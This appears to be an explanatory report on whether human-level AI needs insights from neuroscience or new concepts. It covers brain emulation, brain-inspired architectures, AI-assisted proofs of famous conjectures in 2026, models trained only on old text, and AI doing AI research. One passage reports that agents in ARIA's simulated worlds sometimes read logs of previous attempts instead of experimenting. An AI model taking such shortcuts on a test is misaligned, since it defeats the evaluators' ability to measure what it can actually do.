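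Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the lack of data on what neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs one or two terabytes of memory, the capacity of four to seven of the largest current AI chips, though moving data between the chips fast enough is harder. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts reach about 80% in zebrafish larvae and 50% in the worm, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from whole mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future.

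The report therefore recommends learning the rules that connect structure to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. The first step still needs much work, even in the worm. Researchers also don't yet know which biological details an emulation can leave out. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress may be slow partly because few people have tried.

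### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking in a virtual world. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a model with over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, writes that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and that the claim reached millions of people.

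A few days later, Eon Systems described the fly more modestly. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), it called the project a work in progress that built on existing research, including the published fly connectome and the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, these details only made neuroscientists angrier, and some accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

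One of their objections was that the brain model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, a nerve cord in the body turns the brain's commands into leg movements. If separate software does that job, it could make the legs move convincingly with any brain model attached, so lifelike walking is no evidence that the brain model is accurate. Carboncopies wants the field to agree on definitions and tests before anyone makes such claims again. A useful test would be to disable the same neuron in the model and in living flies and compare the effects, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding.

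### A microprocessor with a complete map

Neuroscientists might not understand the brain even if they had a complete map and complete recordings of it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording explored this possibility in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and record every part. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience and compared the results with what engineers already know about the chip.

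One method was to remove a single transistor at a time, much as neurologists infer the purpose of a brain area from the effects of an injury. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and nearly half stopped all three games. A small number stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Each of these performs some elementary step that its game happened to need and the others didn't, so it would be wrong to call one a Donkey Kong transistor. Other methods found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, and rhythms that looked like brain waves. None of the methods revealed the basic plan of the chip, which fetches instructions from memory, decodes them and carries them out.

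The comparison between the chip and a brain may be unfair. The chip has a few kinds of transistor that switch in time with one clock, while brains have thousands of cell types and areas with different jobs, so an injury to a brain area may be more informative than the loss of a transistor. Neuroscientists also design experiments to test particular ideas. Someone who could run short test programs on the chip, such as one that only adds two numbers, would learn far more than from watching it run Donkey Kong. Lappalainen and colleagues did something similar when they began with a theory of what the circuit was for. Still, the study of the chip shows that routine analysis of perfect data can fail, which is a reason to doubt that larger datasets will automatically produce understanding.

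But the simulated chip did run the games, and for copying brains that may be the most important fact about the study. The enthusiasts could copy the chip from its wiring, without rediscovering its overall plan, because they knew how a transistor behaves. This partly supports Cannon's view that people can simulate what they don't understand. Scientists lack the equivalent knowledge of the brain's parts, meaning how each type of neuron and synapse responds and which chemical signals matter. That gap is much narrower than the lack of a theory of thought, and experiments like those on the worm can fill it piece by piece.

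### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

AI has so far gained more from borrowing ideas from brains than from copying brains. The best-known example of borrowing began around 1960, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found that some cells respond to an edge at a certain angle in one small part of the visual field. Others respond to the same edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area, as if they combined the outputs of several of the simpler cells.

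In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a computer model, the Neocognitron, with alternating layers of these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. Such networks, called convolutional, slide small filters across an image. A unit that takes in a whole image of 200 by 200 pixels needs 40,000 parameters, but a filter that covers a patch of 5 by 5 needs only 25, and the network uses the same 25 across the whole image. This reuse isn't biological, because two neurons in different parts of the cortex can't share a synapse. AlexNet, which won the 2012 photograph-labelling contest, was a much larger convolutional network.

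Hubel and Wiesel's discovery took about twenty years to lead to a working model, and the model took another thirty to transform computer vision. During those thirty years, engineers developed a good way to train such networks, collected millions of labelled photographs and acquired fast graphics chips. This is like the machine with missing parts, with one part supplied by neuroscience and the rest by computing. None of this required a connectome, since Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell at a time, decades before anyone mapped the wiring of even a worm's nervous system.

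Later work suggests that, with enough data, a network can learn for itself what engineers had borrowed from the cat's brain. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut each image into patches and gave them to an ordinary transformer, which has almost none of the built-in structure of a convolutional network. The transformer did slightly worse than good convolutional networks when they trained it on about a million images, but better when they trained it on about 300 million.

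### Dopamine

With reward learning, a theory from computer science explained a discovery in neuroscience. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn when events surprise them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, drew on such work to develop temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in full in 1988. A program that uses it keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward each situation will bring. Whenever it moves from a situation *s* to the next one, *s'*, and receives a reward *r*, it calculates the error in its expectations:

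$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program then corrects its estimate for *s* in proportion to $\delta$.

For example, suppose an animal sees a light just before it gets a drop of juice worth 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. Once it has learned that the light means juice, the unexpected light produces an error of 1, and the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If no juice follows the light, the missing juice produces an error of 0 − 1 = −1.

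Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys. Neurons that release dopamine fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that came before the juice and no longer at the juice itself. When the expected juice did not arrive, they briefly stopped firing. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that these recordings matched the equation, which computer scientists had before anyone knew that neurons followed it.

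Something similar happened twenty years later. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, improved game-playing programs by having them learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Will Dabney and colleagues looked for the same kind of learning in mice. They reported in 2020 that some dopamine neurons behave as if they expect large rewards and others as if they expect small ones, as the method requires.

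These cases support the idea that two fields can produce more together than apart, since neither the recordings nor the equation alone explained dopamine. They give less support to the idea that AI has to wait for neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning owes something to studies of animal behaviour, but it worked in computers before neuroscientists found anything like it in the brain.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

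Developers still present new systems as brain-inspired, and it can be hard to tell whether the brain-inspired part makes them work. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Guan Wang, Jin Li and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence described a network with only 27 million parameters. It has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation, because areas of the brain also work at different speeds. They trained it on about a thousand puzzles, without any text, and reported a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test from the ARC Prize Foundation. The solver must work out from a few examples how to transform a grid of coloured squares. OpenAI's o3-mini, a far larger model, had scored 34.5%.

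The model scored 32% on the foundation's hidden puzzles, which was still remarkable for a network of that size. The foundation then changed one component at a time to see which ones mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size gave a score within about five percentage points of the original. The loop around the modules, in which the model repeatedly improves its own draft answer, mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points. The foundation also trained a version only on the example grids from the test puzzles. It scored 31% on the public puzzles, compared with 41% for the full version, so most of the score came from learning those particular puzzles rather than from a general skill.

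A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the loop, dropped the two-level design and its biological justification, and used a single network of 7 million parameters. In *Less is More* (2025) she reported 45% on the same test, so the brain-inspired hierarchy was evidently not the reason for the score. Thinking about brains may still have helped the designers, who might not have built the loop otherwise. But a developer's account of where an idea came from is poor evidence of why the system works, and experiments that remove one part at a time are much better.

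### Neuroscience or more computation

Anthony Zador and more than twenty colleagues called for closer ties between neuroscience and AI in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They argued that AI lacks abilities that all animals share, such as moving through an unpredictable world and coping with new circumstances. These abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and language appeared only at the end, so they expected human-like reasoning to be a fairly small step once machines had them. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver does.

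They also pointed to energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, some 300 times less than that training run. Like Ord's point about how little text a person needs, the gap suggests that better methods exist, but it doesn't show how to find them or whether AI has to be efficient to be capable.

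The argument from evolution looks weaker than it did. Machines learned to write essays and prove theorems before they could move through a tree as well as a squirrel, so they did not need animal abilities first for much of what people regard as intellectual work. Zador and colleagues may well be right about robots, though.

In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording suggested that the brain trains itself on many objectives, which vary from one area to another and change as a child grows. A language model, by contrast, spends most of its training on one objective, predicting the next word. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argued that AI researchers had paid too much attention to network designs and too little to the objectives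 evolution gave the brain. Detailed maps of the brain regions that produce innate drives might reveal those objectives. Byrnes, who forecasts the sudden arrival of a brain-like algorithm, also divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning.

If Marblestone is right, connectomes could help AI long before anyone emulates a brain. The fly experiments give him some support, because the training task supplied information that the wiring lacked. But Lappalainen and colleagues already knew the task. Marblestone's idea depends on researchers inferring an unknown objective from the wiring, which is considerably harder.

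In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. General methods that make use of more computation, above all search and learning, eventually do much better. He cited Go, speech recognition, vision and chess, where deep search beat programs full of human strategy. He thought the contents of minds were too complex to write into a machine, so researchers should build in only the ability to discover them. The vision transformer, published a year later, fits his account well.

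His examples count less against neuroscience than his conclusion suggests. He included convolutional networks among the successes in computer vision, and their main idea came from research on the cat's cortex. His own method of learning from rewards began with theories of animal behaviour. In both cases engineers took one general principle and ignored nearly all the biological detail. He also chose fields in which more computation eventually helped, so his list can't show how often more computation fails to help.

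Sutton also thinks that today's systems need more than greater size. He told Patel in 2025 that large language models are a dead end because they learn by imitating people rather than from the results of their own actions. He and Marblestone therefore both accept something like the necessity claim, but they disagree about where to look for the missing idea.

A direct test would be to build measured wiring into an AI system and see whether it helps. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes such a test, in which networks that started with wiring based on the MICrONS data did better at decision-making tasks than networks without it. Sutton's argument implies that this advantage should shrink as both kinds of network get more data and computation, as the advantage of convolutional networks did. A steady or growing advantage would be a good reason to spend several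 billion dollars on mapping the wiring of a mouse brain.

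## Discoveries made by AI systems

Steady progress in machine learning could produce breakthroughs if the improved systems do the research themselves, a possibility Allen and Greaves did not discuss. By the end of 2026, AI systems had helped settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But people had stated those problems long before and had agreed on what would count as an answer. If human-level AI needs a new concept, an AI that proposed a concept nobody had asked for would be a closer precedent than these results.

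### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested how well programs predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years the organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The main score is

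$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within *d* ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right position. A prediction with percentages of 60, 80, 95 and 100 scores about 84.

In the decade up to 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins stayed at around 40 or lower. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all the proteins in the 2020 contest was 92, about as accurate as many laboratory measurements. Even at a generous estimate of one point of progress a year before 2018, the second jump alone equaled about 25 years of progress.

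AlphaFold 2 relied on much earlier work. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known protein structures, which experimenters had collected over about fifty years. Biologists had also noticed that when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. Comparing the same protein across many species therefore gives clues about which parts lie close together. The network processed these clues with a form of the attention mechanism used in transformers.

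AlphaFold 2 was a breakthrough because refining the older methods was not producing predictions as good as its own. It shows that machine learning can supply what another science is missing. But people chose the problem, designed the network and decided how to score its predictions, and AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds.

### Proofs of famous conjectures

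AI systems produced much of the reasoning behind the mathematical results of 2026. Several of these results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

One of these is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\nabla^2 u - \nabla p + f$$

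where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure, $\nu$ measures how strongly friction smooths the flow, and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The second term means that the flow carries itself along, which can make small swirls stronger. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call a blow-up. A much simpler equation that behaves this way is $dv/dt = v^2$. If *v* starts at 1, the solution is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In a real fluid, friction works against such growth, and for about 90 years nobody could prove which effect is stronger in three dimensions.

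On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof uses an outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows. Three days later, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", but that it would take its time over the review.

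The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. It is a claim about where the function

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}$$

equals zero, once mathematicians have extended it to complex numbers. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly one-half. If so, primes occur about as regularly as they possibly can. The number of primes below *x* then differs from a standard estimate by less than $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x/(8\pi)$, for any *x* above about 2,700. There are some 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula limits the error to about 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

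Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. His announcement was four pages long. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones.

### What the computer checks cover

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof one day later. A computer can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so volunteers used two separate tools to compare his theorem with the standard Lean definition of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independently written checking programs accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's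 *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

An error now seems very unlikely. The Clay institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers awarding a prize.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but with a different argument from the one in the paper, and OpenAI grants that its models may have found two proofs. The written proof may therefore never have been checked by a computer.

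OpenAI also claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists convened by the company accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code addresses the right problem. But they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The second part of the problem remains open.

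Mathematicians have barely started checking most of OpenAI's other results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), the company released 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many include a Lean proof, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The total means little until mathematicians work out how many are correct and how many of those matter.

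### Whether the proofs needed new ideas

A correct proof of a famous conjecture may contain no new ideas. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complex but had no obvious obstacle that he knew of, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On this account, the field lacked labour, which AI supplied. Witten sees nothing comparable to build on for the second part of the problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If AI soon solves that part too, it will be much stronger evidence that AI can supply missing ideas.

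The Riemann proof is harder to judge because nobody has read all of it. Alpöge credits Claude with one specific suggestion, about how long to make a chain of theta lifts (a way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another). IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this detail alone isn't enough to judge the method. Alpöge also admitted that he had a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, and wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him towards the end. He works for the company that sells Claude and announced the proof around the time of the company's stock market debut, so his account of who did what needs independent support. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has circulated a draft explanation of the methods, which should help.

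In 2025, Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found. A short proof may still exist, but the known one is extremely complicated. Mathematicians had waited since 1859 for an elegant idea, but an AI system and one mathematician proved the hypothesis with an argument too long for any person to have written out. Steady increases in how much a system can write and check may therefore replace some insights that people thought were indispensable.

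OpenAI announced in October that its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which a whole field had assumed. The hypothesis concerns how long it takes to determine whether a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods reduce this to $c^n$ for some smaller *c*, but according to the hypothesis, *c* cannot be brought arbitrarily close to 1 for a standard type of formula. Researchers have used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems have no fast solution. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that three specialists will lead the review, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. If the result holds, AI will have changed what a field believes, although by answering a question that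 people had already posed. Such a change was one of the senses of "sudden" that the critics cared about.

These successes are also selected, so they don't show how often the systems fail. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and researchers at DeepMind reported that their system had solved nine of them, including two that had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection includes 68 open Erdős problems, which each model attempts on a fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. A company that spends far more can probably do better, but the test suggests that in 2026 an ordinary attempt would still fail on most open problems.

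### Disputed credit

Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, because he and Alpöge had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the drafts, and that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. If the two groups did work independently, the timing suggests that AI tools had suddenly made such results easy, but it is not evidence of this if OpenAI drew on the earlier work.

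On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, a blow-up without any outside force (*f* = 0). At the time they had not released a file of numerical data that one key step depends on, so outsiders could not check the whole argument.

A similar dispute surrounds the best-known claim in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, according to Reuters. But a group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. An AI that finishes a project using a laboratory's unpublished results has done something useful, but much less than one that starts from the public literature. Telling the two apart would require a record of everything Claude received and what it added, and a company's announcement is not enough.

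### Finding the question

Some critics argue that solving even hard problems is the wrong kind of achievement to seek from AI. In a 2025 essay, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that science needs a B student who questions what everyone else has overlooked, rather than an A+ student who can answer every question. He wanted tests of whether a model can challenge its own training data and ask unexpected questions that open new lines of research.

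The physicist Edlyn Levine (2023) made the stronger claim in *Cargo Cult AI* that neural networks cannot think scientifically without new algorithms. She imagined a network trained on the observations that Johannes Kepler used to find his laws of planetary motion. She argued that it would predict the positions of the known planets but would never ask why they move as they do, and so would never reach Newton's law of gravity.

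Researchers at Harvard and MIT later ran a similar experiment, training a transformer to predict orbits and then checking whether it had learned Newton's laws. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, the result counts against the idea that good predictions imply an understanding of the cause of what is predicted. However, the transformer had seen only orbits, so the experiment is a fair test of learning from observations alone but a weaker test of large language models, which also learn from what people have written about physics.

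The proofs of 2026 weaken another of Levine's examples. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that two drums of different shapes can make exactly the same sound, so it isn't always possible to work out a drum's shape by listening to it. Levine pointed out that no quantity of recordings could have revealed this, because it takes abstract reasoning about the equation for a vibrating surface. She thought neural networks were incapable of such reasoning, but the 2026 proofs required a great deal of it, so her claim was too strong.

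The record better supports the narrower objection that people still choose the questions. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) quotes an article in which a Greek commentator compares the Navier–Stokes result to finding a needle after somebody else has built the haystack and pointed out where to look. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems and exposed mistakes in some of the experts' own solutions. But the physicist Suvrat Raju told the broadcaster that current models lack scientific taste, the ability to pick a question worth studying.

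John Sous, a physicist at Yale, makes a similar distinction. He and his colleagues reviewed 250 answers that had been marked wrong on physics tests and found a real physics error in only 12. The other faults were in the questions or the marking. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Sous expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He thinks interesting physics begins earlier, when someone builds a model to explain a confusing observation, and he says it is not yet clear whether AI can do this.

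At Yale, AI also runs experiments within limits that people set. Logan Wright, a colleague of Sous's, lets Claude choose the shape of laser pulses, fire them at a rubidium atom and collect the data. In one night, Claude can do work that would take a person a week. This kind of search could find something unexpected, but only among the pulses the equipment can make.

An AI system that only answers questions could still make the breakthrough that human-level AI needs, provided that somebody can state the problem precisely enough to tell when it has been solved. Wuestman and colleagues found that most human breakthroughs also answered a question that scientists were already asking. The inventors of the transformer, for example, were trying to improve machine translation, a task with standard tests and published scores, and their design became a new paradigm for the whole of AI.

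AI systems can also propose topics when asked. One researcher had ChatGPT and Claude suggest ideas in high-energy physics, choose one and write a draft paper together. The systems took hours, but people needed weeks to check the calculations. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper on an approach to quantum gravity that he had worked out with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens (pieces of words). Of these cases, this comes closest to a new concept, but the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he blamed on the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper a publicity stunt, as IO+ reports. If systems can generate theories faster than people can check them, bad ideas will crowd out good ones unless the systems also learn to judge which theories are worth checking.

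### Models trained only on old text

A direct way to test whether a language model can make a conceptual leap is to train it only on text from before a known discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. Instructing a modern model to disregard later knowledge does not work. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and prompted it to continue them in the same style. A program trained to date text still classified the continuations as twenty-first-century prose. In a related test, models answered questions about the period, and up to a fifth of their answers contained signs of later knowledge, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914.

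Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch. The developer of GPT-1900 trained it on text from before 1900, then taught it to deal with observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot bodies, and radioactive decay. For this second stage, the developer trained the model on more physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning about why nineteenth-century physics failed. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for one version on the developer's own physics test and describes a later version as the best.

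That number doesn't show that the model discovered quantum theory. The developer had already picked out the important observations and told the model that they contradicted its physics, which is a large part of what physicists around 1900 had to work out for themselves. Training rewards can also pass on hints. If a person or program grades the answers using knowledge of modern physics, training will push the model towards modern explanations even if it never reads modern text.

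According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training data for the standard version of the model, which was trained on 22 billion tokens, also contained some text from after 1900. The version that scored 0.58 started from a model trained on the same number of tokens, apparently the same model. The developer has since trained a version that excludes later text more strictly.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used stronger safeguards when training TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps and modern catalogue notes, and when they taught the model to answer questions, they took almost every word of the answers from old sources. To check the cutoff, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after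 1913, whereas a modern model's results varied little with the date of the event. This test would reveal a large leak of later text, but probably not a few stray paragraphs about relativity.

The largest of the three is Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing such a model on later inventions like the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation, but they report no results from such a test. They did test whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. It succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best effort, it was given a program that encoded text with a cipher and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly as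 the models got larger.

Later text also leaked into Talkie's training data. The model can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so it may well have learned some nuclear physics.

These models are also too weak for their failures to count for much. Luo and colleagues gave them multiple-choice science questions from school tests, on which a guesser would get about 25%:

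| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so it would be unlikely to discover quantum theory. If it seemed to do so, the first explanation to check would be that the answer was already in its training data or prompts.

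Part of the weakness comes from the data. Software digitizes most old text from scanned pages and makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on a careful human transcription. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. They think they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. For now, researchers who want a strong model must use one whose training data certainly includes the answer, because the models that mostly lack it are weak.

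An invented world avoids this problem because its laws aren't in any book. Researchers at ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, put AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules and score how well the agents discover those rules. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of experimenting. So even in an invented world, a high score is convincing only if the researchers have made sure the agents couldn't get the information any other way.

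### The general relativity test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of the old-text test at a summit in New Delhi in early 2026. Researchers would train an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis said current systems do not generate hypotheses that good, and he estimated that human-level AI was five to eight years away, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). In *The Einstein Test* (2026), Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues propose a more general version that also uses other historical breakthroughs.

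Elon Musk objected that the test sets the bar at superintelligence, since almost no human could pass it. His objection is reasonable, because an AI that fails may still be as capable as nearly every working physicist. A clean pass would be more informative, because it would refute the claim that language models can never produce a new concept.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at DeepMind, thinks that language models would fail to come up with general relativity on their own. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction draws out the consequences of rules, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction invents an explanation. He argues that AI is good at deduction and induction but lacks the mechanism for abduction. Networks learn by reducing errors, and in Einstein's day there was hardly any error to reduce. Newton's theory fitted nearly all observations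 apart from a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. Einstein started instead by imagining that a person in free fall would not feel gravity. According to The Decoder, Zahavy grants that a language model could probably derive general relativity if somebody gave it Einstein's starting assumptions.

Zahavy underrates how much was visibly wrong with Newton's theory of gravity in 1911. In that theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity, published in 1905, rules out any influence faster than light. Physicists could see the contradiction without new measurements, and language models are increasingly good at finding contradictions between written theories.

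His concession also creates a difficulty for Hassabis's version of the test. Einstein published his idea about free fall in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. An AI that had read everything up to 1911 would therefore start with the leap already made, and would mostly have to find the right mathematics. A cutoff in 1906 would be a harder and more informative test. (The current English-only models would miss Einstein's papers anyway, since he wrote them in German.)

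Any test of this kind also makes discovery look easier than it is. Suppose a model proposes a thousand theories of gravity and one is general relativity. The examiners can pick it out at once because they know the answer, but physicists in 1915 would have had to work through all thousand. A fair test would make the model choose a few of its own proposals and say which observations would confirm them.

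### AI research done by AI

For forecasts of human-level AI, the most important subject that AI could research is AI itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and newer models may do better, but the pattern is close to what Sous describes in physics. The agents could carry out well-defined steps but failed at work that only an expert's judgement could assess.

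An earlier system, Sakana's AI Scientist, writes whole papers without human help. In an independent evaluation, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, though one AI-generated paper scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, according to IO+.

Automating only the engineering has a limited effect on the pace of research. If engineering takes a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

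$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If engineering takes up a fraction *f* = 0.7 of a project's time (an arbitrary figure), and choosing questions and interpreting results take up the rest, then making engineering ten times faster makes the project 2.7 times faster. Even instant engineering makes it only 3.3 times faster.

If AI could do all of the research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who might then find still better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips imply that the research needed to double chip density became twice as large after about every five doublings. If AI algorithms followed the same rule, five doublings of efficiency would give the field 32 times as many AI researchers but only twice as much work for the next doubling, so progress would accelerate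 steeply. The loop would slow down only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the one before.

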